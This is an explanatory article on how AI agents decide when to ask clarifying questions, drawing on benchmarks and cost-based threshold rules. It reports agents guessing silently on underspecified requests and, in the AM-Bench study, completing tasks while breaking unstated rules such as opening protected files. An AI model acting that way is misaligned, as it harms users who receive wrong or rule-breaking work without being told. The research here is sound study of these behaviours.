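# Configurable thresholds for when AI agents ask clarifying questions

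## What the agent decides and what the setting changes

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions, such as moving files or sending messages, as well as by writing text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that uses tools and interacts with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". Most current agents are built around a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce and transform text.

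Such an agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and the rest of its context, picks a tool and fills in the details the tool needs. The software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) explains that this step can be another tool call, a question to the user or a final answer. A developer can fix how readily the agent asks the user instead of calling another tool, making it the same for everyone, or can leave it to a setting that the user or the operator (whoever deploys the agent) controls.

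Suppose a user types "archive the old reports" to an agent with access to a shared folder of forty reports. "Old" might mean dated before this year, which covers twelve files, or replaced by a newer version, which covers nine. Five files are old in both senses, and eleven in only one. Seven of those eleven date from earlier years but have not been replaced, and colleagues may still use them. The meaning of "archive" is also uncertain. One company's archiving tool might move files to a folder from which anyone can drag them back, while another's sends them to a records store from which nobody on the team can retrieve them.

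This request is underspecified because, even with the available context, it leaves open more than one course of action the user might want. She and colleagues distinguish underspecification, which depends on context, from ambiguity, which is a property of the words alone. If the company has a written rule that reports become old after twelve months, the word "old" is still vague, but an agent that can read the rule can tell which reports count as old.

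People leave out details that seem obvious or are a nuisance to type. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds two reasons that are harder to fix: users may not yet know clearly what they need, or may lack the technical vocabulary to say it. The paper sorts the missing information into scope (which period, place or population), terminology, and preferences about the result. "Old" is a gap in scope. "Archive" may well be a gap in terminology, if the user means "put out of sight" and archiving in the company's system is more permanent. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives a more extreme example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

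### The agent's options

The agent has more choices than asking or not asking.

| Option | What happens to the forty reports | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up | The agent searches for a written rule, or checks what went into last year's archive | Some delay |
| Ask | The agent asks whether "old" means from before this year or replaced by a newer version | An interruption, and a wait until the answer arrives |
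| State an assumption and proceed | The agent archives the twelve earlier files and reports that it read "old" as "from before this year" | Reading the note, and undoing the work if the reading was wrong |
| Cover several readings | The agent archives the five files on which both readings agree and lists the other eleven | A job only partly done |
| Guess silently | The agent archives the twelve files and reports that it has finished | Nothing at first; a wrong reading may surface weeks later |
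| Stop | The agent archives nothing and reports that the request is unclear | The whole task is still to do |

Looking up the answer is usually the first thing to try, because it takes none of the user's attention, but it works only if the answer is recorded somewhere. Wen and colleagues say the agent has to decide whether more work in the environment can settle the doubt or the missing information has to come from the user. A search can also mislead the agent. For example, last year's archive might reflect the habits of a colleague who has since left, which would make the agent more confident in a wrong reading.

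An agent can take exactly the same action whether it states its assumption or guesses silently, but only a stated assumption tells the user which reading it adopted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly distinguishes making uncertainty visible from "silently committing to one assumed interpretation". How much a stated assumption helps depends on whether the archiving tool lets users restore files. If anyone can move the files back, a one-line note lets the user correct the mistake in a minute. If the move is permanent, a note that arrives afterwards only informs the user of the loss, so the agent would have to state its assumption before it acts and leave time for an objection, which is close to asking.

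An agent can easily cover several readings of a request when its output is text. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a model asked "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can give both figures, each with its year. But an agent cannot both archive a file and leave it where it is, so covering several readings with actions means doing only the part on which they agree.

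### Messages that resemble clarifying questions

A clarifying question is a question about what the user wants. A permission request asks to carry out an action the agent has already settled on, as in "May I move these twelve files?" Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the two in its documentation for programmers. Claude might need permission before it deletes files, or might need to ask which database to use for a new project. Putting both behind one switch would be a mistake, even though both reach the programmer's application through the same function and pause the work until a response comes back. A user who tells the agent to stop requesting permission to move files has not said which files count as "old". Approving a move doesn't settle that either, since someone shown a list of twelve file names may click yes without noticing that seven of the reports are still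 current.

A refusal is also different, because the agent has a clear request and will not carry it out, however the user defines "old." It might refuse because the reports are evidence in a lawsuit and must stay where they are.

In a handover, the agent passes the task to a stronger model. This helps when the first model lacks the necessary skill. It helps less with the reports, because the stronger model has no more information about what the user meant, though it may be better at finding the rule that shows what to do.

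### The asking threshold and the eagerness setting

The asking threshold is the confidence an agent needs in its leading interpretation to proceed without asking. Suppose the agent has searched, found no rule, and is 70 percent confident in the date-based interpretation. It archives the twelve files if the threshold is 60 percent but asks if the threshold is 90 percent, so a higher threshold means more questions.

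A user or operator moves the threshold with the eagerness setting, which may be a slider, a menu of named levels or a sentence in the agent's instructions. Raising eagerness lowers the threshold, so the agent asks fewer questions. This inverse relationship often causes confusion. An agent does not have to compute a percentage to have a threshold. Its threshold may be only a tendency learned in training, visible only in when it asks, and the setting then has to shift that tendency.

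The setting does not change the model's ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more generally that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The essay distinguishes five roles for the user, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who watches it. In the middle role, the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences and direction, and the essay lists when the agent should consult the user as an open question.

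OpenAI's published position also leaves room for adjustment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes agents that fill in the details of underspecified instructions themselves while controlling side effects and favouring reversible approaches. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of the Model Spec treats the advice to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate as a "guideline-level" default. OpenAI designs guideline-level defaults so that context can shift them without an explicit instruction from the user.

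A badly placed threshold produces one of two failures. The first is over-asking, where the agent asks questions whose answers are not worth the trouble of asking. For example, it asks what to name the archive folder, whether to keep the file names, and whether to tell colleagues. Even asking what "old" means would be pointless if the twelve files from earlier years were exactly the files with newer versions, because both answers would lead to the same action. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, therefore pairs its unclear tasks with variants where the agent should go ahead, to measure whether agents ask when the answer affects the action.

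Under-asking means proceeding when a question would have been worthwhile. For example, the agent might archive the seven reports that are still current, and a colleague might discover this the day before a meeting. Over-asking is easier to notice, because every needless question annoys somebody immediately, while a silent wrong guess may never be discovered. A developer who relies on complaints will therefore probably hear too much about the questions and too little about the guesses.

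No fixed threshold prevents both needless questions and avoidable errors for every user. Whether an agent that is 70 percent confident should ask depends on the circumstances. If the user is at the keyboard and the files can't be recovered, a five-second question is clearly worth asking. If the user has gone home, a night's work is queued behind the task, and anyone can move the files back, waiting until morning is worse than proceeding on a stated assumption, which works nearly as well as an answer. The user's knowledge also matters. Someone who wrote the reports can answer at once, whereas a new assistant may have to find out which ones are current. The right threshold depends on how much trouble a question causes and how much harm an error does, and both vary by user and task.

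A setting that moved every threshold by the same amount would work poorly. A user who chooses high eagerness because the agent keeps asking about folder names has presumably not agreed to let it permanently delete files when it is only 70 percent sure what the user meant. Steerability is the degree to which behaviour changes in the right direction, and on the right tasks, when the setting changes. If an agent responds to lower eagerness by asking three more questions about folder names, but still guesses what "old" means when deleting files, its behaviour has changed in the right direction but on the wrong task.

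### Earlier versions of the problem

Engineers faced this decision long before language models, first in machines that read printed characters. If a smudged letter could be an O or a Q, the machine can give its best guess or decline to read it. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the choice as minimising expected loss, or alternatively as minimising errors for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimum rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections.

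*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew out of this work. Usually, one component makes a prediction and another withholds it when confidence falls below a threshold. The designer can weight correct predictions, wrong predictions and rejections separately. The survey distinguishes two grounds for rejecting. An example may be too unlike anything in the training data (novelty), or it may fall where the model cannot recover the right answer (ambiguity). In some ambiguous cases more training data doesn't help, because the input lacks the features needed to decide. The request about the reports is similar, because what the user meant isn't in the forty files, and a better model would have only the same files. A classifier can then only decline, perhaps leaving the case to a human expert, but an agent can ask for the missing information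 and continue.

Automated services began asking users questions with mixed-initiative interfaces, in which a person and an automated service share control of a task. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, described LookOut, an addition to the Outlook mail program. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was middling, and filled in an appointment when it was high. Two thresholds separated these responses, and they could shift with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

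LookOut's users could set its two thresholds directly, or enter their own values for the possible outcomes and let the program compute the thresholds. This was in effect an eagerness setting. LookOut's task was easier than a present-day agent's, though. It had to judge whether the user wanted one known service, and it had a classifier built to estimate that probability. An agent with a shared folder has to come up with the possible interpretations of a request before it can weigh them.

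### Training terms and calibration

How readily a modern agent asks clarifying questions depends a good deal on how its developer trained the model. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge from a vast amount of text. Post-training then refines its abilities and behaviour, partly through further training on selected examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones so that the model produces more of what was rewarded. If training rewards only finished tasks, the model gets no direct reward for asking a question.

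A model needs someone to answer its questions while it practises asking, and employing people for many thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. Developers therefore use a simulated user, a language model that has the missing information and answers the agent's questions in training or testing. In the running example, the simulated user would have the information that "old" means "replaced by a newer version" and would reveal this if the agent asked. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses a simulator with access to the hidden intent and lets the model ask before it gives its final answer. Answering questions takes no working time from a simulated user, so the training designer has to add a penalty for asking by hand.

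Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent is 70 percent confident in its leading interpretation of each of a hundred requests, about seventy of those interpretations will be right. An overconfident agent might be 95 percent confident in the same interpretations. With a threshold of 90 percent, it would ask no questions, and about thirty users would get the wrong job done. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule has the same weakness, since it no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. The paper proposed separate thresholds for separate classes of data. Similarly, an agent could use a higher threshold for the kinds of request on which its model tends to be overconfident.

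## Find out what missing information costs and how often agents ask by default

Before changing an agent's threshold for asking questions, a developer should measure how often the agent already asks and how much its wrong guesses lower its success rate. The developer can run the agent on a task it can do when the request is complete, then delete a detail from the request and run it again. The drop in success rate shows how much the missing detail matters. The developer can then give the agent someone to ask, and measure how much of the drop it recovers and how many questions it asks.

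### Deleting details from complete tasks

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran an early version of this experiment with programming agents. It used SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark (a set of test tasks with automatic marking) of 500 real problem reports about open-source software. The benchmark's compilers had already removed reports that were too vague to act on. OpenAI's GPT-4o model summarized each report, leaving out the details needed for a fix. Agents then worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the full report. In the last condition, the instructions required agents to ask questions, because otherwise they hardly ever did.

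Asking questions helped all six models, though none did as well as it had with complete reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate with complete reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent. These models are old now, and the summaries were probably vaguer than most real reports, since the team found that naturally vague reports from the same source had more error messages, code snippets and file names. The experiment is better evidence that answers help than of how much vagueness lowers success rates in everyday work.

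It also leaves open whether each deleted detail mattered. An agent that isn't told the name of the faulty file can often find it by searching the code. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, ran trials to see which deletions hurt the agent's performance. Their method can start from any well-specified task.

A language model reads the complete request and marks the pieces of information that someone could take out. Each piece is one of four kinds:

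- **Goal:** what the agent should produce.
- **Constraint:** the rules, limits and selection criteria it should apply.
- **Input:** which file, system or data source it should use.
- **Context:** background such as jargon, or who "the team" is.

In the example of the forty reports, the meaning of "old" would be a constraint. The model also gives each piece a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail if the agent used a wrong value) and for guessability (whether the agent could work out the value). The priority of a piece is criticality × (1 − guessability). If the task depends on a filename that the agent might discover by listing the folder, the filename's priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

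The model then rewrites the request without one or two of these pieces. For example, one original request is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a salary file, and to produce a payroll spreadsheet. The rewritten version keeps the files and the spreadsheet but leaves out the calculation.

Finally, agents attempt each variant several times. A variant is outcome-critical if every attempt fails. It is divergent if some attempts succeed but the attempts don't all end in the same state, and benign if every attempt reaches the same successful result, which means the agent reliably fills in the missing information. Some deletions produce a different task with nothing missing. For example, "Find all users between 18 and 34" might become "find all users", which an agent has no reason to question. A second language model checks for such cases so the researchers can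 discard them.

Pu and colleagues generated 233 candidates from 13 office tasks. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. In the divergent and benign cases, about three in ten, agents could do without the missing piece at least some of the time, even though the method favours important pieces. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" did more damage than deleting it, and made 173 variants outcome-critical. This is likely because agents are less likely to notice that something is missing when they see a vague phrase, so they guess confidently.

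The published set has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of outside software tools; 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair; and 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company. Of these, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign. The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't show how often real requests lack information that an agent needs to succeed.

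### How much success the gaps cost

In the tests that allowed questions, the agents could use a tool to ask a simulated user. The user answered only questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgement. The table gives averages across the models, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | Complete request | Details deleted | Details deleted, agent can ask |
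|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On MCP-Atlas, asking recovered 29 of the 52 percentage points lost. On TheAgentCompany, it recovered only 7 of 36, although the simulated user was always available and always had the answer. Pu and colleagues suspect that the problem was the questions agents asked. A language model that reviewed the conversations found that agents had asked too little in 26 percent of the trials with questions, and in 48 percent of those that failed.

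Nearly all the benefit of asking came from the outcome-critical variants. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100 percent to 14 percent on those from MCP-Atlas, then recovered to 70 percent when it could ask. Asking raised its score only from 73 to 77 percent on the divergent variants and from 90 to 100 percent on the benign ones. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on the benign variants when it could ask (85 percent against 95), but that is a difference of only two tasks out of 20. A well-placed threshold would therefore make agents ask mainly on the outcome-critical variants.

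Agents differ in which task variants they need to ask about. In the outcome-critical group from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved nothing without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 percent. A developer who changes the model should measure again, because the new model may not need to ask the questions the old one did.

How much missing information hurts performance also depends on what kind is missing, and the pattern differs between benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 92 percent of the variants with missing context but only 37 percent of those with missing constraints. On SWE-Bench Pro, missing goals hurt performance the most for every model tested.

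In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, and scored separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it stayed within the rules. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

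A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the job and obeyed the rules. The success rate was 76.5 percent with complete requests, 19.4 percent with missing context, 12.5 percent with a missing goal, and zero with missing constraints. Agents without the constraints finished the job about as often as agents with complete requests (77.5 percent against 77.0), but they broke the unstated rules in almost every run.

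The zero is partly a result of the test's design. In one scheduling task, the version with missing constraints omitted a ban on opening protected files and included an invitation to use any "readiness or validation material" that seemed useful. An agent that opens the files after reading this isn't really being reckless. Still, the difference between the gaps matters to anyone who relies on complaints to find errors, because a missing goal tends to leave unfinished work that the user can see, while a missing constraint can leave a finished job with a violation recorded only in the action log.

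Errors can be just as hard to spot in research reports. Wen and colleagues studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long answers with citations. They removed scope, technical terms and preferences from the questions in three benchmarks, and a judge model scored each answer by how well it met the needs behind the original question. Removing all three kinds of detail lowered the three agents' scores by 60 to 65 percent on one benchmark, 40 to 45 percent on another and 26 to 53 percent on the third. Removing preferences alone usually lowered scores much less than removing scope or technical terms.

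The citations didn't get significantly worse. In one case the question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, the agent DR Tulu wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Someone checking the references in such a report would find little wrong. The effect varies by question, and in another case DR Tulu scored higher after the researchers replaced two chemical terms with vaguer ones.

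### How often agents ask when they can

The models Pu and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they used the question-asking tool. The table gives the share of trials with at least one question.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
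| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.5 asked in most of the office trials but very few of the coding trials, so its default rate depends on the task. Asking so rarely hurt its results on SWE-Bench Pro, where the option to ask did not improve its 79 percent success rate but raised GPT-5.2's from 69 to 91 percent. The measured asking rates may also overstate how often agents ask by default, because giving them a tool only for asking the user suggests that asking might be wise.

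The newer models in the tests by Huang and colleagues asked much less often, in 31.8 percent of runs with a missing goal, 15.6 percent with missing context and 4.9 percent with missing constraints. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, since the tasks differ and nobody answered the agents' questions. But agents asked least when constraints were missing, which is also when they broke rules most.

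The harness mattered as much as the model. Agents asked questions in an average of 26.6 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 percent of runs in NullClaw and 3.0 percent in OpenClaw. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model therefore has to measure the default in its own product. It should also check whether its harness runs interactively. The Codex harness ran in a non-interactive mode during these tests, which may have discouraged questions.

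Deep research agents mostly continued without mentioning the missing information. Wen and colleagues used a language model to sort responses into those that asked the user, those that stated an assumption and answered, and those that showed no sign of noticing a gap. The model's labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 192 responses. The ranges below cover the three benchmarks with every removable detail taken out.

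| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |

Stating an assumption was not associated with better answers. In three of the four kinds of rewritten question, answers that stated one lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing missing. This does not show that stating assumptions does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents comment on large gaps and overlook small ones, which they can often fill correctly. Also, the main reason to state assumptions is so that someone can correct them, and nobody in the experiment did.

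An agent that doesn't ask about missing information may still be able to detect that it's missing. The older chat models in *Knowing but Not Showing* often identified 60 to 80 percent of ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity. When they were simply asked to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. The detection rates partly reflect a bias toward calling questions ambiguous, since the models also mislabeled many clear ones. But the difference between judging and asking is still encouraging for anyone building an eagerness setting, because a setting can more easily make a model act on doubts it already has than give it the ability to detect missing information.

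Adding a note of two or three sentences to Sonnet 4.5's instructions changed how often it asked questions. Pu and colleagues ran the model 300 times on MCP-Atlas with different notes, and measured progress by the average share of each task's checkpoints that it passed. Each note described the user's situation and included instructions on how to act. For example, the note about a busy user instructed the model to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, while the note about a waiting user instructed it not to guess.

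| Note about the user | Questions | Gain in progress from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, should not be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting in the session, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 62 questions beyond the 124 asked of the busy user raised progress by 6.6 points, while the next 80 raised it by only 2.3. The model also distinguished between tasks to some extent, asking 0.99 questions per trial on outcome-critical variants with the waiting user and 0.22 on benign variants with the busy one.

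### Questions in everyday use

Benchmarks show what agents do with gaps that researchers made. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what happened when people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but its own questions increased faster. Newer users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted in about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

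Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons why the agent stopped and why people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
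| To get approval before acting | 11% |

These percentages are shares of stops, not of all Claude Code's turns. At most about half of the stops were clarifying questions. That estimate counts every stop to clarify a vague request or offer a choice between approaches, although some of those choices may be technical decisions on which the user has no preference. It leaves out requests for approval, which ask for permission, and requests for missing passwords, which don't clarify what the user wants. An eagerness setting that suppressed every kind of stop equally would also suppress requests for passwords that the agent may need to continue.

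The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The agent probably should have asked a question in some of these cases, but other interruptions corrected mistakes that no question would have prevented. The 32 percent includes both kinds, with no breakdown between them.

Claude asks more questions on more complex tasks, which Anthropic reads as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude draws up a plan before it changes anything, may affect the figures. This caution is justified because a complex task gives an agent more occasions to ask, so the number of questions would probably rise even if it asked at random. The data also come from one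 product, used overwhelmingly for programming.

### Why a question count is not enough

Real sessions don't come with a complete version of each request, so a log of questions cannot show which ones were needed. A controlled test can. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the full problem report or the summary, at random, with instructions that encouraged questions to different degrees. They then counted needless questions on full reports separately from missed questions on summaries. Two of the results make the point, with the overall rates worked out on the assumption that half the reports were complete:

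| Model and instruction | Asked on complete reports | Asked on summaries | Asked overall | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, neutral | 46% | 43% | about 45% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong encouragement | 3% | 82% | about 43% | 89% |

Llama and Sonnet 4 asked a similar number of questions, but Sonnet 4 asked mostly when something was missing, while Llama's choices of when to ask were about as accurate as chance. Stronger encouragement to ask didn't reliably help. Llama went from asking needlessly on 46 percent of complete reports to 93 percent. DeepSeek-V2 went from missing 31 percent of the necessary questions to missing 94 percent, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all. The agents only had to tell detailed reports from summaries that obviously lacked detail, so smaller gaps in real requests are likely to be harder to spot.

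Even when every request is missing information, an agent can ask about the wrong requests. Huang and colleagues estimated coverage, the share of failures preventable by complete information in which the agent had asked a question. It was 37.0 percent for missing goals and 4.2 percent for missing constraints. For this estimate, they replaced the result of each run containing a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This generously assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent makes full use of it. When Opus 4.5 received actual answers from a simulated user on MCP-Atlas, it recovered to 78 percent, compared with 100 percent on complete requests.

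Another possible measure is the gain in success per question. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points from asking, but Sonnet 4.5 used less than half as many questions. In trials with questions, the model reviewing the conversations flagged over-asking 38 percent of the time for GPT-5.2 and 22 percent for Sonnet 4.5. However, an agent that rarely asks can score well on this measure even if it fails most tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question on TheAgentCompany, but it asked in only 18 percent of trials and gained less than 5 points.

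Whether GPT-5.2's extra questions were worth asking depends on how much they would have burdened a real user. Pu and colleagues did not account for the user's time, and their simulated user had no other work for the questions to interrupt.

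## Set the threshold from the cost of a question and the cost of an error

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much trouble it causes the user and how much harm a wrong action would do, so a success rate cannot show it. Both need to be in the same unit. Minutes of the user's time work well when a mistake means rework, and money may work better when a mistake means a lost sale.

### The two-cost rule

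Suppose a question about the forty reports takes one minute of the user's time, including the interruption, and correcting a wrong archive takes four. Let q be the time the question takes, w the time the correction takes, and p the probability that the agent's leading interpretation is right. Assume for now that the answer removes all doubt.

1. If the agent acts now, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × w.
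2. If it asks, it pays q and then acts correctly, so the cost is q.
3. Asking is therefore cheaper when q < (1 − p) × w, which rearranges to p < 1 − q/w.

An agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − q/w, where q is the time a question takes the user and w is the time the user loses if the agent acts wrongly. If a question takes one minute and an error loses four, the threshold is 75 percent. An agent that is 70 percent confident should ask, because acting would lose the user an expected 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 minutes. At 80 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.8 minutes, so the agent should act.

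| Cost of an error, counted in questions | Asking threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (never ask) |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold does as well on average if the agent's confidence is well calibrated. The paper derives the rule for agents that hand a whole decision to a person, but the same arithmetic applies to asking a question. The rule is a version of Chow's rule for machines that read smudged letters. *Removable Defects* (2026), which also starts from Chow, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", meaning that it has to change with the stakes.

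The rule above assigns a cost to every question, including the useful ones. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a decision system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language, assigns a cost only to needless questions. Asking about a clear instruction costs 1, asking about an ambiguous one costs nothing, and carrying out an ambiguous one costs 5. The robot then acts when it is more than 5/6 (83 percent) sure that the instruction is clear, whereas the rule above would give a threshold of 80 percent. Doubling the cost of a question lowers the *CATWAY* threshold to 5/7 (71 percent) and the rule's threshold to 60 percent. Counting every question fits better if q stands for the user's time, since a useful question takes just as long to answer, but counting only needless ones may fit better if q stands for annoyance.

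*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the cost of a question into notifying the person, answering, and the delay until the person is free. The delay can easily be the largest part. If the user has gone home and a night's delay is as bad as five minutes of extra work, the one-minute question about the reports costs six minutes. That is more than the four-minute error, so the agent should proceed however unsure it is.

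If the agent can also search for the answer, it should search longer before asking when a question costs more. In a worked example from Wang and colleagues, there is a 60 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it. A search costs 0.1, an answer from the person costs 1, and each period of delay costs 1. The person is free half the time. The best policy is to ask at once if notifying the person costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after six failed searches if it costs 60. The model doesn't include guessing as an option, so we can't tell from it when guessing would be better.

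The cost of an error can also depend on which interpretation is wrong. If the agent archives by date and the user meant "replaced by a newer version", it wrongly archives seven current reports. In the opposite case, it wrongly archives four reports from this year. If each report takes two minutes to recover, the errors take 14 and 8 minutes to fix (ignoring the old files left behind), and the thresholds for a one-minute question are 93 and 87.5 percent. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) similarly argues that a single threshold cannot be right for a classifier whose false alarms and misses have different costs.

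### Answers that leave some doubt

Users sometimes misread the question, reply "whatever you think", or don't know. Suppose asking prevents only a share r of the errors the agent would otherwise make. The agent pays q and still has an expected error cost of (1 − r) × (1 − p) × w. Asking is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would cost more than the question, so q < r × (1 − p) × w, and the threshold becomes:

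1 − q/(r × w)

When w = 4q, an r of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 75 to 50 percent, and if r is below 0.25, the question isn't worth asking at any level of confidence.

A developer can roughly estimate r by deleting details from complete tasks, as Pu and colleagues did. On MCP-Atlas, the option to ask recovered 29 of the 52 percentage points lost to missing details, so r is about 0.56. At a cost ratio of 4, that gives a threshold of about 55 percent. On TheAgentCompany, it recovered 7 of 36 points, so r is about 0.19, and asking would never be worthwhile at the same cost ratio. These figures understate the effect of a single question because they include runs in which the agent could have asked but did not. Still, an agent that asks bad questions should ask fewer until someone improves them.

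The formula assumes that a poor answer does no harm, which is true of "whatever you think" but not of a confident wrong answer. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, models answers that are wrong at a fixed rate, regardless of what the agent believed before. If that rate is e and the agent follows the answer, asking costs q + e × w, and the threshold is 1 − e − q/w. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, the 75 percent threshold drops to 65 percent. An agent that is already more than 90 percent sure should not follow such an answer even if the question costs nothing. It can do better by weighing the answer against its other evidence, as *CAPTURE* notes.

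Whether an agent should ask depends on the person's knowledge as much as on the agent's uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that a model should defer to an expert when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. The expert may do no better than the model in the cases where the model is least certain. For example, an agent that is only 55 percent confident about the reports would still gain little by asking a new assistant who has never opened them.

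Asking a question occasionally creates its own risk. In Derner's scheme, asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2, twice as much as asking about a clear one, because the robot may carry out the instruction if the person insists. The extra 1 is equivalent to a one-in-twenty chance of an outcome that costs 20.

### What overconfidence does to the threshold

The rule uses the true probability of being right, but the agent has only an estimate. If the estimate is always 10 percentage points too high, an agent with a threshold of 75 percent proceeds whenever its true probability is above 65 percent. If the estimate is always 10 points too low, the agent behaves as if its threshold were 85 percent and asks too often. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that constant overconfidence lowers the effective threshold by the size of the bias, and that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

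The bias does no harm on most requests, because the agent would make the same choice without it. At a true probability of 95 percent it proceeds either way, and at 40 percent it asks either way. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the general principle that a wrong probability does harm only where it leads to a different action. Here, that happens on requests with a true probability between 65 and 75 percent. The loss is largest at 65 percent, where acting loses 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 minutes on average and a question would have taken 1, so the agent wastes 0.4 minutes.

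That maximum is the bias multiplied by the cost of an error, so the same bias can waste much more time when errors are more costly. If a wrong archive wastes 20 minutes, the threshold is 95 percent. The biased agent stops asking when its actual chance of being right is only 85 percent, which can waste up to two minutes on a single request.

If the bias is constant, the developer can add it to the threshold, requiring a stated confidence of 85 percent to get an effective 75. But the bias often varies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated that GPT-5-mini's belief about its own accuracy was nearly right on average, but 38 points too low in one loan-approval condition and 27 points too high in one content-moderation condition. Applying the same correction everywhere would have made some of those cases worse.

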